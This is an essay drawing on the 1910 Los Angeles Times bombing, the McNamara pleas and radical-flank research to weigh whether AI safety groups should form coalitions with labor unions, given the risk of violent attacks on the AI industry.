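Darrow had long thought that his clients were guilty. By November he was negotiating a plea bargain, and Los Angeles employers pressed for an admission in open court before the election. They got it on December 1, when James admitted to the *Times* bombing and John to ordering a later one at an ironworks. Darrow wrote in *Statement Given to Newspapers the Day of Plea of Guilty* that "from the first" there had never been the slightest chance to win, which must have dismayed the workers who had paid for the defense.

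A reporter woke Gompers on a train in New Jersey to tell him about the guilty pleas. According to *Samuel Gompers and Union Men Express Surprise*, a newspaper report on that evening's events, he had tears in his eyes and said that "my credulity has been imposed upon". When asked how the pleas would affect the unions, he snapped his fingers and said they would have no effect, but when asked again later, he conceded, "They are not going to do it any good." That day, AFL headquarters had mailed a newsletter ridiculing the prosecution.

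In a statement that evening, Otis said that organized labor, or desperate members of it, had inspired the crime, and he accused the Socialists of an alliance with the unions. Press' *The McNamaras* (1911) reported that the AFL called the brothers "apostates" at a special session a week later. By then Harriman had lost, with 51,796 votes to Alexander's 85,739.

### Did the pleas cost Harriman the election?

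Contemporaries noticed how quickly some of Harriman's supporters gave up. De Leon (1911), in *The Los Angeles Mayoralty*, quotes a news dispatch about the many Harriman buttons that street cleaners swept up after the confessions. De Leon belonged to a rival socialist party and was glad to blame Harriman's strategy, but many later writers agree that the affair was decisive. Homestead Museum's *The Last Hope of Socialism is Gone* (2020) calls the bombing pivotal for the campaign.

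Johnson doubts that the confession decided the result. Harriman claimed that 20,000 working-class supporters stayed home because of it. Turnout was 66 percent in the precincts he won and 79 percent in those Alexander won, but turnout is usually lower in working-class districts. Even if all 20,000 had voted for Harriman, he would have lost by about 14,000 votes.

Johnson offers a better explanation, based on the voter rolls. California women had won the vote that October, and after the primary a frightened coalition of businesses, churches and both major parties sent 550 canvassers to register them. Precincts where Harriman had won a majority in the primary added 28,000 women, and the rest added 54,000. Registration closed on November 9, three weeks before the pleas.

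Another of Johnson's arguments is weaker. In a sample of 42 precincts, the correlation between the blue-collar share of voters and Harriman's vote was 0.89 in the primary and 0.92 in the final election, where 1 would be a perfect match. Johnson takes this as evidence that the working-class coalition held together, but it shows only that Harriman did better in blue-collar precincts than elsewhere. If the confession had lowered his share of the vote by ten percentage points in every precinct, the correlation would have stayed the same.

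Harriman's share of the vote fell from 44.3 percent in the primary to 37.7 percent in the final. He would have lost even with his primary share, because his opponents no longer split their votes between Alexander and a third candidate. I think the pleas probably lowered his share by several points but did not change the result. That is still a large loss for an ally to suffer over somebody else's crime, and it would have defeated him in a closer race.

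### What labor lost, and what it gained

Los Angeles unions suffered more than Harriman did. PBS SoCal reports that the city's Central Labor Council lost most of its member unions and that the AFL gave up organizing there. Employers ignored the part of the plea agreement requiring them to meet with the unions, and organized labor in the city did not begin to recover until the 1950s. Harriman ran again in 1913, but won only 26 percent in the primary and missed the runoff by about 1,500 votes. He then left politics and founded a socialist colony in the desert.

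PBS SoCal goes further and says the affair made socialism suspect across the country and ended the chance of a broad socialist party. The national damage is harder to see. Eugene Debs, who had refused to condemn the brothers, won about 900,000 votes for president in 1912, or roughly 6 percent, the highest share an American Socialist has ever received.

The Iron Workers lost many members, and a federal jury convicted 38 union men, including the president, of conspiring to transport dynamite, though an appeals court later overturned five of the convictions. The union survived. A century later its California district council supported the state's AI safety bills, and nobody seems to have brought up the dynamite conspiracy.

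Labor also gained a federal inquiry. Twenty-eight prominent people, including the social worker Jane Addams and the lawyer Louis Brandeis, petitioned President Taft on December 30, 1911, to investigate the causes of industrial conflict. Congress created the Commission on Industrial Relations in August 1912, and three of its nine members came from unions. It held 154 days of hearings, at which its chairman questioned John D. Rockefeller Jr. for three days about the massacre of striking miners' families at Ludlow, Colorado.

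Some historians credit the commission with helping to bring about the eight-hour day for railroad workers and influencing the labor laws of the 1930s, while others call this an exaggeration. The bombing was also only part of the reason the commission existed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics traces the commission to a federal report on a strike of 20,000 textile workers in Lawrence, Massachusetts. This suggests that a large strike could help to produce a federal inquiry without a bombing.

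The commission gave reformers a national hearing and may have helped workers across the country years later, but it did nothing for Harriman, and the Los Angeles unions had collapsed by the time it reported. If an attack by displaced workers led Congress to investigate AI and jobs, some AI safety advocates might benefit, but probably not the ones who had campaigned alongside the attackers.

### Research on radical flanks

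The commission looks like a positive radical flank effect, and Harriman's defeat like a negative one. Sociologists and psychologists have studied which is more common. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* classifies a group as radical or moderate by how legitimate outsiders think its goals, rhetoric and tactics are. PauseAI may consider itself moderate because it is peaceful, but someone who thinks a halt to AI development is absurd would already see it as part of the radical flank.

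Haines also did the classic study of the effect, which examined donations to American civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. As Black activism became more radical and riots broke out in many cities, moderate groups raised more from outside donors. Corporations, foundations and the federal government became more important sources of money. The groups that turned radical lost much of their outside support. The most likely explanation is that frightened donors wanted someone reasonable to deal with. But the civil rights movement was also winning major victories in these years, so moderates might have raised more anyway.

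Experiments can separate the radicals' effect from other influences. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement. In each, all participants read the same description of a moderate faction, alongside a description of another faction that was either radical or not. The moderates won more support when the other faction used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical goals alone did not have this effect. The researchers' explanation is that the contrast made the moderates seem less radical and easier to identify with.

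*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports more mixed results from experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles about protests. Depending on the article, the protest was peaceful, had a radical flank or was violent. In the first experiment, 485 people read about a campaign against cuts to sustainable catering at a British university, and the radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking, and the radical flank instead reduced support for the radicals.

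A movement as a whole can still lose support while its moderates gain. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics, which here included inflammatory rhetoric, blocking traffic and damaging property, made people less likely to identify with the movement and less willing to support its cause. After an attack, a safety group could therefore look sensible even as fewer people wanted AI regulated.

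All of these experiments measured what people said after reading a short description. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020), a study of Black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s, provides the best evidence on how actual violence affects votes. The figures here come from PoliSciData's summary of the study. Nonviolent protests were associated with a rise of 1.6 to 2.5 percent in the Democratic presidential vote share in nearby counties, and they were especially effective when the authorities or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Violence by protesters moved public discussion toward law and order. In 1968 it probably shifted between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans, which may have decided the presidential election.

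Places that had riots may have differed from other places in ways that also affected how people voted. To get around this, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain keeps people off the streets, but rain in April has no obvious effect on how people vote in November. If whites moved further toward the Republicans in places that happened to stay dry, the riots are the most likely reason.

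The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present. Racial politics have changed, and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. They were also very different from a single arson at a data center.

| Research | Radical tactics | Who gained or lost | Was that group outside the radicals' movement? |
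|---|---|---|---|
| Haines | Militant activism and riots | Moderate civil rights groups gained donations | No |
| Simpson, Willer and Feinberg | Property destruction or violence, in written descriptions | Moderate faction gained support | No |
| Dasch and colleagues | Radical or violent protest, in invented news articles | Moderates gained in one experiment, radicals lost in the other | No |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* | Mostly disruption and property damage | The cause lost support | No |
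| Wasow | Real violence by protesters | Democrats lost white voters | Yes |

Only Wasow's study examines a situation close to that of a safety group allied with a union. The Democratic Party did not organize the riots, but it lost votes because of them, since many voters connected it with civil rights. Harriman's case looks similar. The more encouraging results concern moderates within the same movement, and they depend on the audience being able to tell the factions apart. The experimenters described both factions to every participant, whereas Los Angeles voters had spent months seeing buttons that presented Harriman and the bombers as a single cause.

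### When a coalition is worth the risk

A coalition can be worth joining even if an attack would hurt it badly, as long as an attack is unlikely enough. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. A safety group wants a bill to pass and must decide whether to campaign for it with a union.

| | Chance that the bill passes if there is no attack | Chance that it passes after an attack |
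|---|---|---|
| Group campaigns alone | 20% | 15% |
| Group joins the coalition | 30% | 10% |

An attack here means one that the public connects with the union. It hurts the bill even if the group has stayed out, because some people will blame every critic of AI. Call the chance of such an attack *p*. The overall chance that the bill passes is then:

- alone: 0.20(1 − *p*) + 0.15*p* = 0.20 − 0.05*p*
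- in the coalition: 0.30(1 − *p*) + 0.10*p* = 0.30 − 0.20*p*

The coalition is the better choice when 0.30 − 0.20*p* is greater than 0.20 − 0.05*p*. This simplifies to 0.10 > 0.15*p*, so *p* must be below two thirds.

Suppose instead that the public doesn't blame groups that stayed out. A group acting alone then has a 20 percent chance whether or not there is an attack. The coalition is better when 0.30 − 0.20*p* > 0.20, which means *p* must be below one half. The case for joining is stronger if the public does blame groups that stayed out, because they then share the blame without having had the union's help.

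Both thresholds are far higher than any plausible chance of an attack before any one vote, but they depend heavily on the invented numbers. SB 1047 had union support and the governor vetoed it, so a coalition may add much less than ten points. If it added only one, raising the chance without an attack from 20 to 21 percent, the threshold in the first version would fall from two thirds to one sixth. The damage could also outlast the bill, as it did for the unions of Los Angeles. If an attack also hurt coalition members' chances on later bills by the equivalent of another 30 points, with no further harm to outsiders, the threshold would be about 22 percent with the original ten-point benefit and below 3 percent with the one-point benefit.

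A group that takes this seriously should therefore spend less time guessing whether an attack will happen and more time asking what the union would add and how long people would remember the connection. The calculation leaves out one reason to join, which is that a coalition might make an attack less likely by giving angry members a lawful campaign that seems to be making progress.

### What has changed since 1910

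The Iron Workers' officers chose the targets, paid the bombers and sent them across the country, so people were right to blame the union, though not allies such as Harriman. The recent attacks on AI companies and their supporters have come mostly from individuals or small anarchist cells, not from unions. If a laid-off union member acting alone burned down a data center, investigators would probably find no orders from union officers, and the union's allies would have a much better defense than Harriman had.

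The lack of a command structure also makes violence harder to stop. John McNamara could have stopped the bombings by not ordering any more. A union president today could only ask an angry member to stop, and would first have to know about the member's plans.

Gompers condemned the *Times* bombing at once, so prompt condemnation, such as PauseAI's after the attack on Sam Altman's home, does not set today's advocates apart from him. His mistake was to promise that no union man had done it and then spend months raising money on that promise. PauseAI never claimed that the suspect was innocent or a plant.

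Gompers also had to wait far longer for the truth. Fourteen months passed between the bombing and the guilty pleas, and over the last seven his federation grew more committed to the brothers' innocence. In the Altman attack, police arrested the suspect within about an hour and a half, and he was carrying a document that explained his motive. Allies who learn the facts that quickly have less time to take a public position that later embarrasses them.

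Safety groups won't always learn quickly who carried out an attack. Months after the shooting at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis, no arrest had been publicly reported. If police eventually charged a member of an allied union in a case like that, and handled the arrest as badly as Burns did, the union would ask its partners to stand by him. A safety group could reasonably demand that he get a lawyer and a fair trial, but it should leave the question of his innocence to the court, even if everyone else in the coalition is publicly calling him innocent.
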